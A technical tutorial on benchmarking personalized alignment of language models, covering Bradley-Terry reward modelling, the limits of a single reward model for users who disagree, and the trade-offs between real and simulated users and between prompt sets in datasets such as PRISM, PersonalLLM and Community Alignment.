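# How to Benchmark Personalized Alignment of Language Models

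## What a personalized alignment benchmark measures

Personalized alignment adapts a language model to the preferences of one user instead of the average of many. In ordinary alignment, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more of what people chose. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools everyone's choices, which erases differences in how much detail people want, what tone suits them and where they stand on disputed questions. Researchers have therefore proposed dozens of techniques that keep track of who made each choice. A benchmark for personalized alignment is a fixed collection of users, prompts, responses and labels, with scoring rules for comparing these techniques with each other and with a model that ignores the user.

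Here, "user" means the person, or simulated person, whose preferences the model should fit. An annotator is whoever supplies a label. This is often the user, but it can also be another person or a language model.

### From preference pairs to rewards

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the preferred one. From many such pairs a reward model learns to score responses so that preferred ones score higher. Most of this work relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, the Bradley-Terry model sets

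P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

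The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, so a reward of 4 means little by itself. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the learned scale can vary widely between users, which makes it harder to train a single language model on everyone's rewards. Accuracy on preference pairs avoids this problem because it depends only on which of two responses scores higher for the same user.

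Personalization adds the user u as a third input, so the reward r(x, y) of a response y becomes r(x, y, u) and the rest of the formula stays the same. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation. A model whose scores depend on u is a personalized reward model. The natural comparison is a generic baseline, a model trained or prompted on the same task with no information about the individual user.

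### Why one reward model cannot serve two users who disagree

Suppose two users ask how vaccines work. Response A runs to five paragraphs and response B to two sentences. The first user always picks A and the second always picks B. (The case is invented, but Poddar and colleagues use the same contrast between detail and brevity.) A generic reward model receives identical inputs both times, so it has to settle on a single difference d = r(x, A) − r(x, B). Its training loss on the two labels is

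−log σ(d) − log σ(−d),

which is smallest at d = 0, where the model gives each response 50%. Any move away from zero improves the fit to one user and damages the fit to the other by more. If the model has to choose anyway, it will be right for one user and wrong for the other, whichever way it goes. More labels would not help, and neither would a larger network, because what the model lacks is the identity of the person asking. A personalized reward model can set d to +3 for the first user and −3 for the second.

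The failure is harder to see when the groups differ in size. If three users want A and one wants B, the best single reward difference is log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance of A. The model picks A every time and scores 75%, but it is always wrong for the fourth user. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A single reward model converges on the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much each group contributes. Its distance from a given group's own reward has a lower bound, which rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted concision. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive sentences and ignored length.

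This argument applies only to contested pairs, those that users label differently, and it is hard to tell from existing votes how common these are among real people. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank up to 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 people who had voted on the website Chatbot Arena. On average, one person's ranking had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. They took this as strong evidence of individual taste, but the correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, on the same votes. Twenty chatbots form 190 possible pairings, and the average person had submitted only 59 distinct queries, so much of the apparent disagreement is probably noise.

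### Predicting a choice and generating a response

Benchmarks test two tasks. One is prediction, in which a technique receives a prompt, two existing responses and some information about a user, and must pick the response that the user chose. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) divides each user's pairs into a context set, often only 5 to 15 pairs, that the technique can learn from, and a target set that it is tested on. The score is accuracy, the fraction of target pairs on which the technique gives the user's preferred response the higher reward. This kind of test is inexpensive because the same labels can be reused for any number of later techniques.

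In generation, the system writes a new response, and the benchmark measures whether the user likes it. This is the task that matters to chatbot users. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's goal as finding, for each user, a policy (a model that produces text) whose responses earn the highest average r(x, y, u). But new responses have no labels, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the users in an existing dataset are no longer available to rate them. Researchers therefore use language models as judges, which tend to favour majority tastes.

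Accuracy at predicting preferences appears to be a poor guide to the quality of generated text. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a weak link between the two for ordinary reward models. The most direct test for personalized ones comes from Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. For each researcher's abstract, they used the researcher's own title as the preferred response and the title of a similar abstract by someone else as the rejected one. They then used various reward models to steer a 7-billion-parameter language model token by token, and scored the generated titles from 0 to 100 by the words they shared with the researcher's own. Although the accuracy of the best-performing methods' reward models ranged from roughly 65% to 85%, their generated titles scored between 45.9 and 46.0. Simply putting a few of the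 user's earlier examples in the prompt produced a score of 48.9.

Word overlap with a title is a narrow measure of what a user would like. Steering generation token by token also requires a reward model to score fragments, when it may have been trained on complete responses. The usual alternative is to sample many complete responses and keep the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared the two approaches using one personalized ranking model. On seven of nine datasets, steering a single response did better than taking one unselected sample but worse than choosing the best of four, and the gains from choosing kept growing well beyond four samples. So some of the gap comes from how a system uses its predictions.

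The gap remains when reward models select among complete responses. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) call it the "proxy gap" in *Personalized RewardBench*. They ranked six reward models by their accuracy on fixed pairs and by the quality of the responses they selected from 16 candidates. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, and it was 0.37 when the reward models were used to train the language model instead. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts quality. Their benchmark did have higher correlations than the two older test sets they tried, which had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but with only six models a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

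*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that people judged personalized responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language models acting as judges gave the personalized responses inflated scores. Accuracy on fixed pairs is therefore good evidence about prediction, but for generation it is only a reason to run the second test.

### The techniques under comparison

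*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts personalization techniques into prompting, retrieval and training on preferences. For a benchmark, it helps to divide them further by where each technique stores information about the user.

- One model per user: a separate reward model learns from each user's labels alone. Dong and colleagues found this a strong baseline, but it needs many labels from everyone and learns nothing from similar users.
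- A shared model with a learned user vector: all users share one network, and a short list of numbers represents each of them. Some methods learn a vector for each known user during training. The method of Poddar and colleagues infers it from a few of the user's labels.
- Mixtures of shared reward components: the system learns a small set of reward functions common to everyone, and each user gets a set of weights over them. In LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, a new user requires only new weights.
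- Few-shot or meta-learned adaptation: training rehearses the arrival of a stranger. The model repeatedly sees a few labels from one user or group and has to predict the rest, so that it learns how to adapt.
- Prompting: a language model receives the user's earlier choices in its prompt, or a persona inferred from them. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, writes such a persona and keeps the examples that help most.

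Newer systems do not always fit under one heading. For example, *P-GenRM* is a personalized reward model that turns a user's preference signals into structured chains of evaluation.

A method that looks up a stored vector for each user has none for a held-out user, whose labels were not used to train the method's shared parts. It first needs some context labels from that user, and a fair benchmark has to specify how many it allows.

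### A small invented benchmark and three claims

Later sections use one example with invented numbers. Eight users label the same 100 prompts, each with two responses, which makes 800 labels. For each user, 75 prompts are for training and 25 for testing, which gives 600 training labels and 200 test labels in total. A set of pairs that every user labels is called a shared questionnaire, and it exposes disagreement directly. If five of the eight users prefer response A on some pair, a generic baseline can be right for at most five of them on that pair.

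Suppose the generic baseline predicts 128 of the 200 test labels correctly (64%) and a personalized reward model predicts 140 (70%). The personalized model's advantage is six percentage points, or 12 labels, which averages 1.5 labels per user. Because the test uses existing responses, it measures only how well each model predicts labels, but a researcher might still draw any of three conclusions from the result.

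The most modest claim is that the personalized reward model would predict these eight users' choices better than the generic baseline does on further prompts of the same kind. This generalizes from the 25 test prompts to similar prompts, but not from the eight users to other people. That is enough for a company building an assistant for a fixed team of eight.

A claim about new users requires treating the eight users as a sample from a larger population. To support it, the benchmark has to test the technique on held-out users, and the sample size that matters most is then the number of people, no matter how many labels each one supplies. Two users with unusual tastes could account for most of the twelve extra labels, and if so, another eight people might show no advantage.

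The most ambitious claim is that one technique is better than another in general. To support it, the result must hold across different populations, prompts and underlying language models, and when someone else writes the code. Results on PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of chatbot responses, show how easily a result can fail to hold. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe on held-out users, against 61.0% for a generic Bradley-Terry model. Rezk and colleagues ran their own comparison on PRISM and got 66.0% for LoRe and 77.9% for the generic model. The two groups used different underlying models and different splits of the data, and Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's released code did not reproduce the published gain. Since results from PRISM, which has well over a thousand users, don't settle which technique is better, a questionnaire with eight users won't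 either.

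## Choosing the users: real people or simulated ones

The eight users in the worked example could be eight colleagues, eight IDs from a website's log, or one language model prompted with eight descriptions. Any of these would supply 800 labels and could produce the same two accuracy figures, but the figures would support different claims. A user is simulated if the labels come from a prompted language model, a reward model or a fixed rule. Many benchmarks use simulated users because it is expensive to find real people who have each labeled many pairs, and because real people seldom label the same pairs.

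### Real people

Preference data is useful for personalization only if it records who made each choice, and much of it doesn't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) notes that HH, a widely used Anthropic dataset, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not separate them by annotator.

The TL;DR dataset from 2020 kept its annotator IDs. Each item is a Reddit post with two summaries, and annotators marked the better one. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had contributed the most labels. At least one of the five differed from the others on 49% of pairs, but each agreed with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time. It is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to taste, because nobody knows how often these annotators would repeat their own choices. Summaries of strangers' posts also leave less room for taste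 than a chatbot's advice does, and the five annotators who labeled the most are not a representative sample of readers.

Chatbot Arena has far more people but far fewer labels from each. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models, and vote. One release contains 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half each. To get a usable test set, Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five preference pairs, removed prompts that a language model rated as unsuitable for personalization, and kept only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. That left 131 users, about 1% of the original number, with a median of seven pairs. *P-GenRM*, from February 2026, still uses the same 131 users. The advantage of this source is that people were asking their own questions for their own reasons, but voting was anonymous, so a user ID may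 not always correspond to one person.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to collect individual preferences. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial. They wrote their own prompts, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In later turns they rated two responses from the model they had liked best.

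To turn these ratings into preference pairs, Ryan and colleagues paired every response in a turn with every other and dropped pairs whose ratings were less than 10% apart. Four ratings can yield six pairs, so someone who loves one response and dislikes the other three produces three labels from a single reaction. In their filtered version, the median user has 22 pairs from 14 prompts. PRISM's great advantage is that each choice comes with a detailed profile of the person who made it. But its participants skew White, Western and educated, and because everyone wrote their own prompts, it does not show two people choosing between the same responses.

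Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang and colleagues, partly fixes this. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A comparison here is one turn of a conversation, in which the annotator picked a favourite from four responses, so it yields three preference pairs. The median annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, against 6 and 19 in PRISM. Some prompts came from the annotators and others from the researchers, and 2,582 prompts have choices from at least ten people each. The researchers also prompted a model to write responses that expressed different values.

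This is the strongest of the four sources for a benchmark about people. However, its 3,603 annotators didn't all see the same prompts, and any two may have few in common. It was also expensive to make. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, while PRISM paid £9.

### Users assembled from forum posts

Forums contain millions of opinions, and Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) used them to build AlignX, a dataset of over 1.3 million examples, about 1.2 million of them from Reddit. Their paper has the title *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, but the users are not individual Reddit members. For privacy, the researchers discarded all usernames. They then built each example in four steps:

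1. Take a post with several replies. A language model grades each reply on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness or the way it handles conflict.
2. Pick two replies with clearly different grades and declare one of them the preferred response.
3. Search other posts for 16 replies whose grades resemble those of the preferred response, and treat them as the user's own writing. Assemble 16 earlier choices in a similar way.
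4. Ask a language model to compare the two replies and describe a person who would prefer the chosen one.

These users are simulated. People wrote most of the text, but each user's history combines comments by different strangers, and a rule rather than a person assigns the labels.

The method of construction also makes one of the tests too easy. On AlignX's test set, Li and colleagues' best model predicted 91% of choices when given the written description, but only about 60% when given the assembled comments or choices. If the test examples follow the same recipe, the description is derived from the same pair the model must rank, so it reveals much of the answer. Li and colleagues describe AlignX as a testbed and acknowledge that it contains little interaction between real users and language models. It is better suited to training at scale than to measuring how well a system would serve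 a particular person.

### Users written as descriptions

The most common way to simulate a user is to write a description and have a language model choose on that user's behalf. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential example. It defined three dimensions with two opposed options each: a response could suit a schoolchild or an expert, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. Taking one option from each dimension gives eight users. GPT-4 supplied the training labels, but it was given only one preference at a time, so no label records what a user would choose when two preferences conflict, for instance when the user wants both warmth and brevity but the friendlier response is longer. The evaluation gave each dimension one vote.

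To create richer characters, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) started *PERSONA* with demographic attributes sampled from the US Census Bureau's survey records. They added personality scores, values and quirks, then had GPT-4 fill in the rest and remove inconsistent profiles. This produced 1,586 personas with 200 preference pairs each. For every pair, GPT-4 first answered a prompt without seeing the profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewrite. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

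That figure shows that GPT-4 recognizes its own adjustments, but it also suggests a weakness in the design. The tailored response always wins, so a generic baseline may score well by learning what tailored text looks like, without any information about the persona. The responses also differ from persona to persona, so the dataset has no shared questionnaire.

*FaST*, by Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), introduced two small datasets in which every user labels every item. The users in DnD are 10 characters from a fantasy role-playing game. GPT-4o wrote the characters and 200 situations, of which 129 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. It also wrote three possible actions for each situation, then played each character and chose an action, which gives 1,290 labels. ELIP has 100 questions that the researchers picked by hand from a Reddit-based collection, with four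 GPT-4o responses per question. Its 8 users are defined by nearly the same style combinations as in Personalized Soups, and GPT-4o made all 800 choices.

Here every user faces exactly the same options, and anyone can read a profile and see whether a choice makes sense. But the 18 users have only one annotator. Suppose that the reward behind each label has two parts:

r(x, y, u) = p(x, y, u) + h(x, y).

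The first part, p, comes from user u's profile, and the second, h, comes from GPT-4o's own tendencies, perhaps towards caution or tidy explanations. Adding more simulated users averages out the oddities of individual profiles but not h, which is the same for all of them. As a result, the simulated users are more alike than real people with those profiles might be. h can also give an advantage to methods that predict the users' choices with GPT-4o or a model trained on its output.

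Grog, an impulsive half-orc barbarian, shows how such habits can affect a dataset. Thonet and colleagues had a smaller GPT-4o model rate how well the actions chosen for each character fitted that character's profile. Grog's actions scored 2.87 out of 5, against an average of 3.46 across all characters. They suggest that none of the socially careful actions GPT-4o tends to write match his aggression well.

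### Users built from reward models

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) represents each simulated user as a weighted mixture of ten publicly available reward models, rather than as a written profile. It collects responses from eight strong language models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts and scores every response with all ten reward models.

Zollo and colleagues first draw ten non-negative weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares of a whole. In practice, this means drawing ten independent random numbers from a gamma distribution whose shape is set by a parameter α, then dividing each by their total.

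Second, compute the user's reward for each response as the weighted sum

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) · RM₁(x, y) + w₂(u) · RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀(u) · RM₁₀(x, y),

where RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the scores from the ten reward models. Third, for any two responses, label the one with the higher reward as preferred. The same weights apply to every prompt, so one draw gives a user who can label the entire dataset, and another draw gives another user.

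An invented example with three reward models shows how this creates disagreement. Suppose response A beats response B by 2 points on the first model but loses by 1 on the second and 4 on the third. A user with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 prefers A, because its weighted lead is 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.1. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, A's lead becomes 0.2 − 0.1 − 3.2 = −3.1, so the user prefers B. If all three models had scored A higher, no choice of weights could have made a user prefer B.

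The parameter α controls how mixed the users are. When it is large, all ten weights are close to 0.1 and everyone has much the same taste. When it is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model. The average sum of the squared weights makes this precise. For ten models it is

(1 + α) / (1 + 10α),

which is close to 1 if one model has all the weight and close to 0.1 if the weights are equal. Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 for their main experiments, which gives 1.05 / 1.5 = 0.70. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum of their squares cannot exceed the largest weight, so the largest weight is at least 0.70 on average. Most of the thousand users in those experiments are therefore modified copies of one of ten reward models.

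Even without this clustering, a thousand users who are each a mixture of ten reward models can differ in at most nine independent ways, because each user's ten weights must add up to 1. A user's choice between two responses depends only on these weights and on how much higher each reward model scores one response than the other. The number of distinct tastes may be lower still, because three of the ten reward models come from the OpenAssistant project and three more from a single developer's series. Increasing the number of users from 1,000 to 10,000 measures this population more precisely, but does not add preferences missing from the ten models.

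The structure also suits some methods better than others. LoRe, for example, represents each user as a set of weights over shared reward functions, which is also how PersonalLLM simulates its users. Success on PersonalLLM would show that such a method can recover weights of this kind, but not that real people's preferences have that form.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zollo and colleagues compared their PersonalLLM users with two alternatives. The first was persona prompting, in which a model scores responses on behalf of a described person. They took 500 descriptions from a public collection and had one reward model score the responses for each. On about 90% of the 1,000 test prompts, a majority of the personas preferred the same one of the eight responses. A majority of 1,000 PersonalLLM users agreed on only about half of the prompts. At least five of the eight responses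 were someone's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts with the PersonalLLM users and 30% with the personas.

This is good evidence that a prompted reward model can give many different user descriptions the same taste, but weaker evidence that PersonalLLM's users are realistic. The comparison was between ten reward models and one, and a thousand users have more chances than 500 to pick an unusual favourite. More importantly, the amount of disagreement in PersonalLLM depends on α, which the researchers choose. A benchmark can easily contain too much disagreement as well as too little. In the versions that Dong and colleagues analysed, at least one user dissented on 100% of pairs in Personalized Soups and 87% in PersonalLLM, compared with 49% among the five human annotators of TL;DR.

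The second comparison was with people. Zollo and colleagues had their simulated users answer multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of US opinion surveys. They scored each question as 1 minus the distance between the simulated and human distributions of answers (roughly, how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other), so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The simulated population scored 0.839 against the US public as a whole. For 59 of 60 demographic groups, it matched the group's answers more closely than the older language models in the comparison did.

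The margins were often small, however. For people aged 18 to 29, PersonalLLM scored 0.840 and ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.828, so a score above 0.8 evidently doesn't require much resemblance. The score is also based on each question separately. If 60% of people and 60% of simulated users say yes to each of two questions, the score is perfect, even if the simulated users who say yes to both are nothing like the people who do. Personalization depends on how a user's answers relate to one another, because a method has to predict the user's next choice from earlier ones. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely depict human behaviour. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an artificial image-recognition test on which progress still carried over to real applications.

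Castricato and colleagues tested their approach on people more directly by asking 80 participants to imitate 20 personas, four participants per persona, while choosing between responses to 10 questions. GPT-4's choices mostly agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that GPT-4 and human readers interpret a description in similar ways, but not that a real person who fits the description would make those choices, since the participants weren't expressing their own preferences.

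*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It used GPT-4 to choose on behalf of 50 famous people, from politicians to athletes. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time, but they too were guessing what someone else would like. The paper cites earlier findings that GPT-4 is about as good as a person judging on someone else's behalf, but less reliable as a substitute for the person concerned.

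People and GPT-4 can rank techniques differently even when they apply the same stated preferences. Jang and colleagues used 24 crowdworkers to check their GPT-4 evaluation. Among comparisons that had a winner, GPT-4 favoured Personalized Soups in 53% over a competing method that trained one model on all eight combinations of preferences, while the crowdworkers favoured the competing method in 56%. Both margins are narrow, so the reversal may be partly chance, but it matters for a benchmark meant to separate close competitors.

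Even if each individual is simulated well, the personas as a group may not represent the intended population. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", while only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative. PERSONA samples unusually carefully, but it follows the US population, and the values and quirks it adds come from lists and a language model.

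### What simulation provides and what it assumes

Simulation lets a researcher create a thousand users in an afternoon and generate as many labels for each as an experiment needs. In PersonalLLM, researchers can also see each user's real weights, so when a method fails they can check whether it misjudged the user or judged the user correctly but used the information badly. All simulated users can answer the same questionnaire, which rules out differences in their prompts as an explanation for differences in their scores. Unlike the participants in PRISM, simulated users also remain available to judge text generated by new techniques.

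Simulation also requires strong assumptions. Users built from fixed formulas never contradict themselves, so their accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, is 100%, whereas Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. A technique that needs clean labels may therefore look better in simulation than it would with people. Prompted language models can answer differently from run to run, but a dataset that stores one choice per question hides this variation. A partial remedy for reward-based users is to draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always choosing the response with the higher reward, so that the lower-reward response is sometimes chosen when the two are close. This would not reproduce other patterns that human inconsistency may have, such as the effects of fatigue or a change of mood.

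Simulated users also have only the kinds of preferences that a benchmark's design allows. ELIP uses three style dimensions, PersonalLLM uses ten reward models, and PERSONA uses whatever GPT-4 associates with a profile. A real user might care about something else, such as whether a recipe suits what they have in their kitchen. Adding more simulated users would not reveal that a technique fails to account for such a preference.

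### Matching the source to the claim

| Dataset | Users | Labels per user | Who or what supplies the labels | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, most active annotators | 5 | Varies | Human annotators judging summaries | Checking a method on real but narrow choices |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | 131 | Median 7 pairs | Website visitors, on their own prompts | Learning from very few labels |
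| PRISM | 1,500 | Median 19 rated turns | Paid participants, on their own prompts | Claims about new people; links between profiles and choices |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 67 choices | Paid annotators in five countries | Claims about new people; real disagreement on the same responses |
| AlignX | No lasting individuals; 1.3 million examples | One target pair per example | A rule applied mostly to Reddit replies | Training at scale |
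| Personalized Soups | 8 | No combined labels; 10,000 training prompts | GPT-4, one preference at a time | Following opposed style requests |
| PERSONA | 1,586 | 200 pairs | Assumption that the tailored rewrite wins | Following detailed profiles |
| PersonalLLM | As many as needed | Any number, over 10,402 prompts | Weighted sums of ten reward models | Varying the number of users and labels; recovering a known truth |
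| DnD | 10 | 129 choices | GPT-4o | Comparing readable profiles on a shared questionnaire |
| ELIP | 8 | 100 choices | GPT-4o | Comparing style preferences on a shared questionnaire |

The users in a benchmark should belong to the population named in the claim. A claim about the company's fixed team of eight needs labels from those eight people, and simulated users can't replace them, however many there are. Community Alignment can support a claim about new annotators in its five countries, and the filtered Chatbot Arena data can support one about frequent visitors to that site. A general claim about techniques needs several real populations. Adding simulated users helps most if they come from different generators, since additional characters from GPT-4o repeat the same habits as the first ones.

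Simulated users alone are enough to support claims about how a technique works, such as whether it can separate two users with opposite tastes, how quickly it improves with more labels, or whether it recovers the weights that produced the data. Failing such a test can be more informative than passing it, because a method that cannot learn a fixed mixture of ten rewards from hundreds of perfectly consistent labels is unlikely to cope with real people, who are more complicated and less consistent. The exception is a method that relies on a language model's knowledge of human types, for example by inferring a persona from a few choices. Such a method may do badly on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users don't represent types of people, and still do well with real users.

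## Choosing prompts and responses on which users differ

If all eight users in the worked example preferred the same response to every prompt, a generic baseline could do as well as any personalized reward model, and researchers could not use the 800 labels to measure personalization. How much users disagree depends on the users, who writes the prompts, how the two responses differ, and which pairs the researchers discard afterwards.

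### A shared questionnaire or each user's own prompts

A shared questionnaire, like the one in the worked example, makes users easy to compare because they all choose between the same responses. If people instead write their own prompts, as they do when they use a chatbot, the questions are realistic and people care about the answers. But no two users judge the same pair of responses, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in topic.

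PRISM shows how this happens. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of its opening prompts into 22 topics and found that people's choice of topic varied with their background. Women and non-binary participants asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Topic also affected which chatbot people liked. The model zephyr-7b did well in conversations on controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 has little information about them. GPT-4 would then look less popular with men even if men and women had the same taste.

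PRISM also includes clusters of prompts in which different people happened to ask the same thing. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Preferences still differed between people within such clusters, which is good evidence that topic doesn't explain all the disagreement in PRISM. However, each participant received freshly generated responses from a random selection of models, so even these 14 people weren't choosing between the same texts.

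A benchmark can credit a technique with learning a user's preferences when it has only learned which topics the user asks about. Suppose one user asks only for recipes and picks numbered lists, while another asks only about politics and picks balanced paragraphs. Each might have chosen as the other did if they had swapped prompts. A personalized reward model could still beat a generic baseline here, because the user's identity indicates the kind of question. This would not show that the technique had learned anything that distinguishes these two people from others who ask the same questions, though it may be useful in a product, since the recipe user will probably keep asking for recipes.

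Some techniques can't learn from data in which no two users judge the same pair of responses. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe each user by a set of weights over shared reward functions, as LoRe does. Their method starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each response pair. In PRISM every column would have a single entry, which can't show whether the user has an unusual taste or the chosen response was simply better. They had a language model play PRISM participants and add labels, which gave 50 labels per prompt. This solved the overlap problem, but their PRISM results are mostly about simulated users. Methods that read the text of the responses depend less on overlap because they can learn from similar pairs, but measuring how often users disagree still requires it.

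A shared questionnaire also has drawbacks. With 800 labels, it covers 100 prompts instead of 800, and many of those will be on subjects a given user would never ask about. Someone who doesn't cook may have no real preference between two recipes. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people answer less consistently about subjects in which they have little stake, so a shared questionnaire is likely to produce noisier labels.

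Community Alignment combines the two approaches, but only its opening turns can serve as a shared questionnaire, because annotators write every later prompt themselves. A small benchmark could similarly give every user the same core prompts, let each user add some of their own, and report scores on the two sets separately. If a technique's advantage appears only on users' own prompts, the topics they chose are a likely explanation.

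### Responses that differ in ways people care about

The two responses to each prompt must appeal to different people. Let d(u) be user u's reward for response A minus their reward for response B. A pair is informative about taste when d(u) is clearly positive for some users and clearly negative for others. If d(u) is close to zero for everyone, the labels are nearly random. If it is large and positive for everyone, perhaps because B is wrong or a refusal, all users pick A and a generic baseline gets every label right.

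PRISM contains both unhelpful kinds of pair. The models compared in the first turn vary widely in quality, and participants tended to rate refusals low. In later turns, both responses come from one model and are more alike in style and content, and people's ratings of them are closer together. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to limit each response to 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't distort the comparison between models. That was sensible for ranking chatbots, but it mostly removes the choice between detailed and brief answers, and preference for detail is among the most obvious ways users differ.

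Using more models does not necessarily produce more variety. Zhang and colleagues tested this by surveying 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries as Community Alignment. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses. One was an ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers curated the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the answers.

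People's choices covered all four combinations of values in every country, while the models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people's scores were above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

The spread of human scores is probably exaggerated. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a typical person's score on one of them is based on about seven choices or fewer. Someone with no leanings, who picked at random from three responses worth 0, 0.5 and 1, would have an average score that varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Some people therefore appear far from the centre only by chance. The models' scores average over more prompts, so they have less of this noise.

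Counting the values that models express in their responses gives stronger evidence. Researchers collecting preference data usually draw several responses independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of words. Only 15% of sets of four responses drawn this way, on average across models, included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably widen the range of values, because different words can express the same values.

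Zhang and colleagues' solution, negatively correlated sampling, is to have one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then make each response different from the previous ones. This raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. If four independent samples include a traditional response 15% of the time, each has about a 4% chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 23 independent samples, assuming the chance is the same for every prompt.

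Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied responses help models learn. They prepared three versions of PRISM's opening turns, with the same prompts but different responses: independent samples from one model, the original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. GPT-4o labelled each version according to a chosen value, such as traditionalism. The researchers then trained models on the labels and measured how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers closer to that value than the original model's. For the three methods that changed the model's weights, win rates stayed close to 50% with independent samples, whether from one model or 21, and rose to roughly 70–90% with negatively correlated samples.

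The same judge supplied the labels and the scores, so this experiment is weak evidence of whether people would like the results. Zhang and colleagues kept the judge constant to isolate the effect of the responses, and the design works well for that. A model can't learn a preference from pairs in which neither response expresses it.

The first turn of each conversation in the Community Alignment dataset includes three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary Llama response. Including an ordinary response is a good idea that other benchmarks could adopt. Responses written to differ may be further apart than anything a user would normally see, which makes disagreement look more common than it is in everyday use. If most people choose the ordinary response, they probably did not want the variations. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, so researchers can check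 whether they were responding to the intended difference or to something else, such as a factual error.

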